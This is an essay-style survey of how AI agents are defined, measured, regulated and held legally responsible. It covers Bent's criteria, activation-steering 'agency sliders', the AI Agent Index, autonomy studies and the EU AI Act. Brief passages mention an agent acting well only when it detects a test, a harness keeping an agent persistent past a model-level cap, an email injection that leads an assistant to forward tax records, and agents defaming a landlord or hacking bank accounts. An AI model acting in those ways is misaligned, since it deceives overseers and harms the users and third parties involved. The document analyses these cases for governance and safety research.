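*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the question of what an AI *is* with the questions of how people can identify it and which obligations it would be useful to assign to it. One of its examples is an AI system that causes harm years after its owner's death, which raises the question of who is responsible.

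Leibo and colleagues suggest an answer from maritime law. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and, if the owner doesn't come to defend it, have it sold to pay the claim. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. They contrast this way of holding a thing liable for harm with the status of the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The river's status mainly concerns what people owe to it. They argue that lawmakers could similarly choose different combinations of rights and duties for different AI systems. The A-corp, discussed above, is another way to establish a legal entity that can be held responsible for an AI's actions.

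The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable, which gives its owner a reason to appear in court and the victim something to collect. The mailbox assistant would probably have no resale value, and seizing one copy might leave another running. Asking separately who is responsible for an agent doesn't guarantee a satisfactory answer.

As pragmatists, Leibo and colleagues would probably have little patience with a dispute about whether the assistant is *really* an agent, but they still have to say which systems they are writing about. They describe long-running agents that maintain state, remember past interactions and adapt their behavior. This description is about what systems do over time and applies whether or not they have owners, which is why Leibo and colleagues can go on to ask what to do about those that don't.

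Perhaps the best reason to leave controllers out of the definition comes from rules that require them. Suppose a law requires every car to have a registered keeper. If having a registered keeper were part of the definition of "car", a vehicle without one would not be a car, so the law would not apply to it and nobody could break it. In the same way, a system without an owner violates Ferreira's requirement only if it is still an agent. So people who think every agent should have a controller have a particularly strong reason to leave controllers out of the definition.

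Not every document has to use the neutral definition. The Digital Transformation Agency is advising government departments, which should give their agents permissions and limits. But it would be clearer to present these as conditions for using an agent than as part of its definition.

### Pets, wolves and strays

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview from July 2026, the Harvard law lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives. If a pet Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner. If a wolf bites you, there is nobody to sue. Weinstock rates agents on two scales, *domesticity* and *dangerousness*, and gives an example of each combination:

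| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | *Pomeranian*: an Air Canada chatbot that offered a discount the airline didn't want to honor | *Pitbull*: an AI system that a military uses |
| No clear owner | *Fox*: an agent that spread false rumors about a person who had rejected its code | *Wolf*: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The comparison with wolves fits a neutral definition well. A wolf is a canine whether or not anyone owns it, and people who live near wolves have good reason to count them. Weinstock's own definition fits less well because it describes agentic AI as acting "on behalf of a user or person", which a wolf doesn't do. But Weinstock adds that the most important element is that the system is autonomous and affects the world directly, which is also true of wolves.

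Weinstock describes two ways agents could end up without a responsible person. In the first, so many layers of agents report to other agents that no one can connect an agent's actions to any principal. In the second, people "set it and forget it", and an agent keeps running after its task has stopped being useful. Weinstock compares such an agent to a stray dog, and the dead user's mailbox assistant seems to be an example.

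The two problems can also occur together. Suppose the assistant had asked a second agent to chase unpaid invoices, and both kept running after the user died. Ferreira's rules allow authority to shrink as one agent delegates to another, but never to grow. Someone who looked only one step up from the second agent would find the assistant and might conclude that nothing was wrong. They would have to trace the chain of delegation to the top to discover that the user had died.

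A weakness of Weinstock's scale of domesticity is that it combines having a responsible party with being controllable. A dog that slips its lead still has an owner but is out of the owner's control, while a stray has no owner but may be easy for an animal shelter to catch. Likewise, a company may be clearly responsible for an agent that ignores commands to stop, while anyone with the right password could shut down the dead user's assistant.

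"No owner" can also mean that nobody has found one. Someone presumably set up the agent that spread the rumors, so it may have an owner whom nobody has identified. The person it harmed may see no difference at first, but an investigator could still find that owner, and might search forever if the agent had none.

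## What the choice changes in safety research

Safety researchers have to decide which systems are AI agents before they can count, test or limit them. Bent cites two papers at one AI conference with "agent" in their titles. In one, a hierarchy of language models made medical decisions. In the other, researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach programs open-ended tasks such as hide and seek. A test designed for either kind of system would reveal little about the other.

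### Three requirements and five scales

Bent proposes a yes-or-no test followed by scores. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- *Environmental impact.* Its actions change its surroundings in a lasting way that others can observe or measure.
- *Goal-directed behavior.* It pursues objectives through plans of several steps and adapts them to circumstances. The objectives can come from outside or from the system itself.
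- *State awareness.* It keeps and updates a representation of its environment, which lasts from one interaction to the next and influences its decisions.

A basic chatbot fails all three. A recommendation system might pass if it keeps a record of each user and really pursues a goal, but Bent thinks many only match statistical patterns.

Systems that pass are then rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behavior, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Bent uses "agenticness" to mean the degree to which a system has these features. A personal assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and remembers preferences is intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. An ordinary robot vacuum is intermediate on autonomy and temporal coherence, since it stores maps and a cleaning history,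 but it can't improve with experience.

The four-clause definition and Bent's test classify several systems differently. Bent's test does not require initiative, so a travel assistant that acts only on request passes it but probably fails the first clause of the four-clause definition. A vacuum that follows fixed rules also passes Bent's test, although it has no AI component. Bent's test seems to exclude an assistant that keeps no notes and works out what it has already done from its sent mail, even though that assistant acts over time.

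Scores preserve information that a yes-or-no test throws away. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) also decline to define agency as a binary property, but their reason is that people understand the concept in many different ways. Anyone who wants to count agents or ban some of them still has to choose a cutoff, though scores make it easier for others to see where the cutoff is and argue for a different one.

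### What researchers can already measure

Bent left the design of quantitative measures to later work. In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent surveyed existing measures and sorted them under the five dimensions.

Environmental interaction has the most mature measures. In navigation, for example, an agent gets a full point for reaching its destination by the shortest path and half a point for taking a path twice as long. For tool use, researchers can check whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments. Goal-directed behavior also has simple measures, such as the percentage of tasks completed.

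Autonomy is harder to measure. Most of the measures in the survey are scales with levels described in words, and they don't all describe the same thing. One is based on what the system can do without help, another on the AI's role, and two on what the human does. The survey also includes a few counts, such as how often a supervisor has to step in.

The section on temporal coherence is the weakest. It relies almost entirely on one 2026 source, by McCants, which proposes tracking how far a system's internal state has moved from a reference state. One of its measures is a *hysteresis index*, the average distance between the states that the same test input produces at two different times. Lassiter and Bent present a low value as a warning that the system has become too easily swayed. But a perfectly steady agent would produce the same state both times and score zero, so a low value could indicate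 either a steady agent or an easily swayed one. Lassiter and Bent recommend that researchers develop benchmarks for state awareness and memory.

The situation is a little better than this suggests, because the survey puts some measures of behavior over time under other headings. The heading for environmental interaction includes measures of drift, and the one for learning includes a test of whether an agent still uses a fact correctly many steps after finding it.

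The survey has no separate dimension for initiative. The closest measure is the "volition" scale from Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which the survey places under goal-directed behavior. The scale runs from 0, for a system that depends entirely on prompts, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. The mailbox assistant could score 3 for launching tool interactions independently, or 0 if the timer's message counts as a prompt. An evaluator would have to settle that question before using the scale.

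### Where time, initiative and a controller appear

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harms, so they chose four characteristics that make a system's behavior harder for people to foresee or control:

- *Underspecification* is how far a system can achieve a goal that its operators or designers provide without being told how.
- *Directness of impact* is how far it affects the world with no human in between.
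- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone designed it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning* is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

A search engine leaves its user to choose, read and summarize papers. A system that writes a literature review from a topic is more agentic, because the user no longer specifies which papers matter. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, and say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because they affect only the product they are making.

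In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines a system's power with the importance of its environment. A system with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation but 3 in the physical world, the same as a system with complete control of a simulation. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo scores 1 for efficacy and generality, while Claude scores 3 for both. Ranking them by autonomy alone would miss most of what matters for safety.

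In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose a shorter list: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. They intend all three to be independent of intelligence. The table compares these frameworks with the definition examined here.

| Framework | Time | Initiative | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | Absent; the system chooses how to act, not whether to | Operators or designers provide the goal |
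| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Part of goal complexity, through long or ordered plans | Only at the top of goal complexity, where a system generates its own goals | A principal appears in every autonomy level except the highest |
| Bent | State awareness and temporal coherence | No separate measure | Not required |
| Boddy and Joseph | Goal persistence | Absent; independence means proceeding without asking | Not required |
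| Four-clause definition | Required | Required | Deliberately left out |

Every row involves time, though in some this means planning ahead and in others remembering or persevering. Initiative is nearly absent, which is understandable because most systems from 2023 to 2025 waited for a request. As a result, a developer could add a heartbeat to an agent without clearly changing its score on most of these scales.

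Building a principal into the scale causes a different problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's middle levels describe a principal who stays engaged, gives input or takes over when something goes wrong. Their highest level is for systems that can perform *all* tasks without oversight. The mailbox assistant whose user has died has nobody to give it input and can't perform all tasks, so it has no obvious level. A safety researcher looking for unsupervised agents would want a scale that includes it.

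### Turning agency down inside a model

Boddy and Joseph want regulators to be able to measure and cap an agent's agency, which they divide into three dimensions. *Preference rigidity* is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without stopping for clarification. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles, changing its methods if necessary.

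They propose to find these properties in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. The method would work like this:

1. Researchers collect scenarios of several steps that illustrate a dimension, such as persistence.
2. They train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations. A reader probe scores how much persistence is present, and a control probe supplies a direction *v* that should change it.
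3. Someone sets a target score between −1 and 1.
4. While the model runs, software changes the activations *h* at chosen layers to *h* + α*v*, and adjusts the strength α until the reader probe's score approaches the target.

The result would be a set of "agency sliders". An agent for critical infrastructure might have low rigidity and independence but high persistence. Regulators could require tests before release and set both industry-specific limits and an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

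Boddy and Joseph report no experiment and say that the approach needs empirical validation. Their main precedent is 2024 work in which Chen and colleagues used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. That is encouraging, but a model can represent a user's age at one moment, whereas persistence shows up over many steps. It isn't obvious that a single direction in the activations corresponds to persistence.

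An agent that behaved well only when it detected a test could mislead someone who looked at its outputs, but it would probably have a harder time misleading a probe inside the model. However, the model is only part of the agent. Suppose a regulator capped the persistence of the model in the agent pursuing a deposit. The model might give up after one unanswered email, but an hour later the harness, which is ordinary software, would call it again with the same goal and notes. The agent as a whole could therefore stay persistent. To prevent this, the cap would also have to cover the timer and the memory, which are not visible in the activations.

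These dimensions are also probably not independent of intelligence, since making *reasonable* assumptions and finding another way around an obstacle both take skill. Lowering preference rigidity may not always make an agent safer. It should make the agent more responsive to its user, but it could also make it more responsive to a stranger who emails asking for the user's tax records.

### Thirty agents out of 95

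The AI Agent Index is a public catalog of agents and their safety features. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), described the distinctive risks of agents using Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. For the latest edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, started with 95 candidates and kept 30. They offer no new definition of an agent, but they had to decide what to include, so their criteria do much the same work. As of the end of 2025, a system had to meet all four agency criteria:

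- *Autonomy*: it works with little oversight and at least shares the planning with its user.
- *Goal complexity*: it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, from a high-level request.
- *Environmental interaction*: it can choose its tools and write to a computer, not just read from it.
- *Generality*: it can handle vague instructions and new tasks.

It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills.

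The 30 agents are 12 chat applications, 13 platforms for automating business tasks and five browser agents. Selecting agents by protocol would have produced a very different list, since 20 of the 30 support MCP and only six, all business platforms, support A2A.

For safety researchers, the most useful results concern missing information. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 agents showed "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four came with any safety evaluation of the agent itself. These figures describe only what companies published, and a company may have run tests and kept the results private.

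The four-clause definition would remove some of the most autonomous systems on the list. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works at the top two of the five autonomy levels described earlier and gives its user little chance to intervene once it has started, but it starts when someone prompts it. Six business platforms fit the first clause better, because agents built on them can respond to a new email or a change in a database without human involvement. These agents still qualify only if the model decides whether and how to act, rather than carrying out a fixed response.

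The definition would also add many systems. The Index excludes agents that only write code, agents that companies use internally and anything that takes engineering skill to set up. Staufer and colleagues excluded these to concentrate on widely used products, which is a sensible use of limited time, and not because they fail to be agents. The Index's count of 30 is therefore not an estimate of how many agents exist, and an unreleased agent inside an AI company may be more dangerous than any on the list.

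Excluding Comet is a serious drawback if the purpose is safety, because an agent that someone asks to book a flight can empty a bank account just as easily as one that starts on its own. Researchers who adopt the four-clause definition should therefore not use it to decide which systems to test for harm. They would do better to test both kinds and record initiative separately, since it affects when harm can happen and whether anyone is likely to be watching.

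### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to measure autonomy without running the agent. Running an unfamiliar agent costs money and may be dangerous, but its code shows what its developer allowed it to do. They studied applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

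| Attribute | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Some of these are easy to find. AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values: "always", "terminate" and "never".

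Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven had at least some agents that never waited for a human. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.67 for orchestration to 0.30 for actions. Cihon and colleagues explain that actions are hard to judge because developers can add their own tools. The low figure may also partly reflect how kappa is calculated. When most applications belong in one category, raters would often agree by chance, so even frequent agreement can produce a low kappa.

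Code inspection works fairly well for the second and third clauses, because a reader can see whether a model chooses the actions and whether the program stores notes for later. It works less well for initiative, because code can show a timer but not what the model does when the timer fires. For example, a rating based on code would have overstated the initiative of the OpenClaw agents that hardly ever used their heartbeats. Code inspection also counts programs that nobody runs and misses those whose code is secret, including the 23 of 30 agents in the Index that are fully closed.

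### Autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what agents actually did. Its researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but they could examine a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' software only one call at a time.

A study of Claude Code measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these durations are probably out of date, but the findings about users may last longer. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about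 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

Claude scored each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The groups with the highest autonomy included status checks during heartbeats, which averaged 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Another was monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages, which closely matches the mailbox assistant and averaged 7.5 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk.

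The two measures would rank the mailbox assistant very differently. A ten-second check counts as very little autonomy if autonomy means time spent working, but as a lot if it means acting without explicit instructions. Neither measure is wrong, but a headline about rising "autonomy" could refer to either.

The four-clause definition is narrower than the one Anthropic used for this study and would exclude many of the calls, such as those that make a restaurant reservation at someone's request. But nobody could apply its third clause to this sample, because Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into runs. A thousand calls might come from one agent working for a month or from a thousand programs that each made one call. To count agents that act over time, a company would need to link their calls, and how to do that without invading customers' privacy is still an open problem.

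### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Anthropic summarizes their reason as risk scaling with autonomy. The two might be connected because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain, a system can become more autonomous only if people direct or oversee it less. If less oversight means more risk, a fully autonomous system, which has no oversight, is the riskiest kind.

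That reasoning alone doesn't explain why to forbid the last step rather than an earlier one, since every earlier step adds risk too. A natural answer is that people can still correct mistakes until they give up the last of their control.

The argument therefore depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Cihon and colleagues cite American guidance from 2005 under which a system is fully autonomous if it should accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. Many factory robots would meet that definition, and few people want to ban them. Russell and Norvig, whom Chan and colleagues quote, say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own learning. That definition does not concern oversight. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, users still have an emergency off-switch for agents at the highest level. Only something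 like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's highest level, with no oversight or control, clearly supports the argument's conclusion.

Some of Anthropic's results seem to count against the premise that more autonomy means more risk. Heartbeat checks had high autonomy and almost no risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored higher on risk (4.4) and much lower on autonomy (3.2). But people presumably let agents act alone mostly where little can go wrong, so comparing different jobs can't settle whether autonomy itself adds risk. Researchers would have to give the same agent the same job with more and less oversight and compare the harm.

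Like Mitchell and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable, but they make an exception for a system that is robustly aligned, has significantly limited capabilities and has wholly contained effects. A game-playing program in a sealed simulation might meet these conditions, but few commercially useful agents would, so the two positions are close in practice.

Others disagree about how much control is enough. Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This position is compatible with a ban on full autonomy, because a user who watches and interrupts still has control. Boddy and Joseph expect companies to keep developing agents, and would rather cap agency at different levels for different uses. They also discuss Bengio and colleagues' "Scientist AI", which goes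 further than Mitchell and colleagues do in one respect, because it would explain the world without acting in it.

Under the four-clause definition, an agent can act on its own initiative for years while its user keeps full authority over it and can stop it at any time. An argument against full autonomy is therefore not an argument against agents in this sense, and anyone making it has to say separately how much control people must keep and when. The mailbox assistant, for example, had a supervisor when someone set it up but had none after its user died. A rule about what companies may develop would not have applied to it, because nobody developed it to run without oversight.

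## What the choice changes in law and regulation

A legislature can regulate AI agents without defining them, as the European Union has done so far. The EU AI Act does not define "agent", and the duties it imposes depend on what an AI system is used for and what role each company plays. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a company offering an agent should begin by listing the agent's external actions, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, and that this matters much more than classifying the agent's architecture.

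### One assistant under the EU AI Act

Suppose a small software company sells the mailbox assistant, which runs on a language model from a larger AI company, and a property firm buys it for its staff. The Act gives each of them a different role:

- The AI company is the *provider of a general-purpose model*. It must supply technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.
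- The software company is the *provider* of the AI system, because it puts the assistant on the market under its own name.
- The property firm is the *deployer*, because it uses the assistant under its authority.

Someone who uses the same assistant only for personal email has none of these roles, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

As long as the assistant only sorts mail, drafts replies and sends alerts, it is not a high-risk system. Its main obligation under the Act is transparency, which means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. This is easy for a chatbot but harder for an assistant that writes to strangers on its user's behalf. Data protection law also covers the personal information in the emails, and the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications.

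An assistant that had no heartbeat and read mail only on request would have the same classification. Autonomy matters more if a system is high-risk, because Article 14 then requires human oversight suited to its risks, level of autonomy and context. Nannini and colleagues argue that for some irreversible actions, such as sending an email or a payment, reading the logs afterwards would not be enough oversight.

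### When its uses change

The property firm now advertises for a receptionist, and applications arrive in the inbox. The office manager adds a line to the checklist asking the assistant to rank the applicants. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The firm thought it was buying office software, but it could acquire a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

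The rules may also apply to the software company. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply.

A persistent assistant could also start ranking applicants without any new instruction. It might notice which applications the manager opens first, save a note about the pattern, and gradually begin to flag similar candidates as urgent. The Act's closest concept is a *substantial modification*. This is a change, after a system goes on the market, that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

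- Behavior that the provider anticipated, tested and documented, such as choosing from a known list of tools, is not a substantial modification.
- Learning that updates the model's weights after release may be one, if the assessment did not cover it.
- *Emergent drift*, as when stored memories slowly shift what an agent does, is the hardest case. EU product law expects changes to come as separate events, like software updates, and drift has no obvious date.

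In the receptionist example, there may also be no conformity assessment to compare the assistant's behavior with, because it was not high-risk when the software company sold it. Article 25 assigns responsibility to whoever changed the system's purpose, but here one company supplied a memory and another left it switched on, so it is unclear which of them, if either, would become responsible.

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, so that a provider can tell drift from ordinary variation. They argue that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements, which they described in April 2026 as already binding. The EU has since postponed those requirements to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National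 Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A firm that ranks applicants with its assistant today therefore doesn't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, though it does have to follow data protection law.

### Definitions in other official texts

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026 and updated it in May of that year. The framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and instead lists common features, chiefly some independent planning and action over several steps toward a goal that a user has set. It concentrates on agents built on language models but accepts that others follow fixed rules.

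The January version usefully separates an agent's *action-space*, meaning what it is allowed to do, from its *autonomy*, meaning how far it can decide "when and how to act towards a goal". An agent that can only read a database has a small action-space even if nobody supervises it. Deciding when to act is close to initiative, but the framework grades autonomy by how detailed the agent's instructions are and how often a human approves its work, so adding a heartbeat would not clearly change an agent's grade.

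The US standards institute NIST offers only a working description of AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* refers to agents "capable of autonomous actions" that should work securely on behalf of their users. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), NIST had asked a month or so earlier for evidence on how to measure and improve the security of such systems, evidently without thinking it had to settle the definition first.

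Some American states have had a legal definition of a software agent for more than two decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an *electronic agent*, which need not involve AI, as a program or other automated means used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, without review by an individual.

| Text and term | Autonomy | AI component | Persistence | Controller |
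|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | Varying levels, with no clear minimum | Yes, through inference | No | No; other articles assign roles |
| European Data Protection Supervisor, "agentic AI", as reported by Nannini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly: pursues goals and not isolated tasks | No |
| Singapore, "agent" | Usually some | Not always, though the framework concentrates on language models | Several steps; memory is optional | A user sets the goal |
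| NIST, "AI agent" | Yes | Yes | No | Acts on behalf of users |
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, "electronic agent" | Works without human review | No | No | Someone uses it |

None of these texts requires initiative. The definition of an electronic agent comes closest, but it also covers programs that only respond. The Singaporean and American descriptions of AI agents assume there is a user, and Australia's definition assumes someone assigns permissions, so they fit the mailbox assistant less well after its user dies.

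California took a different approach in a law its governor signed in October 2025. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI can no longer defend a civil lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault, so they are not liable for everything their AI does. The law covers AI in general, so a company gains nothing under it by disputing whether its product is an agent.

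### A technical label and a legal status

Common-law agency requires the agent to agree to act under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* emphasizes that this relationship gives the agent power to change the principal's legal position, usually by dealing with a third party. If you authorize someone to sell your car, their signature can bind you to a contract with the buyer. The relationship is also *fiduciary*, so the agent has to act for the principal's benefit and not its own.

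Software can produce some of the same effects. A program that sells a company's products can commit the company to a sale, perhaps at half the intended price. A human agent who did this could owe the company compensation, but a program has no money and owes no duties. The article therefore treats agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and warns against treating software as a legal agent. Engineers already know how to limit a program's authority through the interfaces it uses, but they have given less attention to loyalty. A travel assistant that steers its user toward hotels that pay its maker a commission could meet every clause of the definition examined here and still be a bad agent in the legal sense.

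Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues in *Silicon Agents* (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026) that "AI agent" is a functional and technological label, not an accurate legal one. Today's AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot give legal assent, take on fiduciary duties, hold property, act as trustees or bear responsibility themselves.

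*Governing AI Agents* reports that most scholars seem to agree that AI systems are not agents in common law, though a few have proposed treating them as "constructive agents". It suggests a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law strengthens as a system becomes more autonomous. It also cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who thinks agency law stops being useful just when an AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble. These two views conflict less than they seem to. A more autonomous system behaves more like a human agent, which makes the comparison more tempting, but autonomy doesn't enable it to consent or pay damages.

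McCullagh's argument is persuasive as an account of current law, but a legislature could change that law by granting some AI systems legal personality, as the A-corp proposal would in effect do. The argument doesn't count against defining an agent by its conduct, since that definition makes no claim about legal status. It does show that calling a system an "agent" doesn't imply that it can bind its user or owes its user loyalty.

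McCullagh also considers what happens when an outsider takes control of an AI system. In the earlier example, a stranger's email caused the mailbox assistant to forward its user's tax records. On McCullagh's account, the developer or deployer would ordinarily be liable only if its own conduct, such as poor security, had contributed to the risk. The stranger's crime might also break the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the harm. Since the stranger may be impossible to find, the user could have no one to sue. McCullagh thinks this gap is a reason to consider strict liability or compulsory insurance.

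### The phantom agent

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) accept that AI systems are not legal persons but argue that the law can still treat their conduct as intentional. Courts can find intent without knowing what a person actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behavior had reasonably seemed serious. Courts can also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent.

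They separate three questions. *Status* is whether something is a legal person. *Attribution* is whose intent and responsibility the law will find in an action. *Governance* covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. A court can answer the question of attribution without giving the AI any status. To decide when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional, they propose that courts weigh five factors:

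1. *Autonomy and initiative*: whether the system starts actions or chooses its methods without a human controlling it at the time.
2. *Goal persistence*: whether it keeps adapting and pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
3. *Inducement of reliance*: whether its designers made it likely to win people's trust or affection.
4. *Opacity*: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
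5. *Deployment context*: whether it works in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

In the example of the agent trying to recover a deposit, the user asked only for the money back. After three unanswered reminders, the agent finds the landlord's employer and writes to them that the landlord is a thief. The agent chose this method itself and persisted through several failures, so the first two factors favor treating the letter as intentional. The context is fairly ordinary, which counts somewhat against that conclusion. Gervais and Nay expect the answer to vary with the area of law, so a court might find intent for a civil claim but not a criminal one.

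The first two factors closely resemble two clauses of the definition examined here, which suggests that initiative and persistence matter to lawyers as well as engineers. But a court would weigh them with other factors and for a particular purpose, and no single feature would decide whether the system was "really" an agent.

The evidence for goal persistence is limited. In 50 trials with successive failures, Gervais and Nay found no agent that drifted from its objective, even when it stopped carrying out the task. This shows persistence through failure. Arike and colleagues did find goal drift, but their agents faced competing goals over long contexts, so the two findings don't conflict.

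Gervais and Nay argue that the law can treat an AI's conduct as intentional without effectively making the AI a person, because attribution works one legal question at a time, gives the AI no rights and leaves responsibility with people. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result when it held Air Canada liable and rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements.

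That reply works well when a company has put its own chatbot on its own website. It is less helpful when developers, deployers, integrators and users share control over what an agent does. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each of them controls. The five factors help decide whether the letter to the employer was intentional, but they don't determine what share of the damages the user who said "get my deposit back" should pay.

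### Whom people hold responsible

Juries and judges also bring ordinary intuitions about causes to such cases. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested these intuitions with British and American volunteers. In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which the AI did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on several scales from 0 to 100, and on average gave the AI 80.4 as a cause of the harm and the user 42.2. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of those gaps, which is a fairly large effect.

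In the second experiment, the researchers varied the AI's autonomy by giving three groups different versions of the story. They report groups of 54, 56 and 52 people, a total of 162, although they say they recruited 159.

| Who chose what | AI as cause | Human as cause | Effect size | Blame for AI | Blame for human | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52 | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
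| Human chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

When the human decided to hack the banks, people mostly held the human responsible, even though the AI carried out the theft. They mostly held the AI responsible when it made that decision. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal of getting money made no significant difference to their causal ratings. If this holds beyond this story, initiative matters less to ordinary judgments of responsibility than to the definition examined here.

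The human asked for a crime in the first version but made an innocent request in the second, so the results may not be due to autonomy alone. People may have blamed the human less in the second version because the human had done less wrong, whatever they thought about the AI. A better test would keep the human's request equally innocent or equally guilty and change only how much the AI decided. All three versions involve the same crime, so the results may not apply to an assistant that forwards the wrong email.

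Further experiments suggest that people judge humans and AI differently. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the human's and the AI's roles, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause, even when both did the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user but not to the AI.

These findings describe intuitions, which lawmakers don't have to follow. California's law counters them by barring defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. Otherwise, a jury that saw the AI as the main cause of a theft might not hold anyone else responsible.

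### Buying and testing agents

Loose definitions can cause problems before any lawsuit. *Lost in Definition*, a policy brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares how leading technology and consulting firms describe agents. Of seven features, autonomy was the only one all the firms required, and they disagreed even about that. For example, IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that a customer service chatbot is a rudimentary agent.

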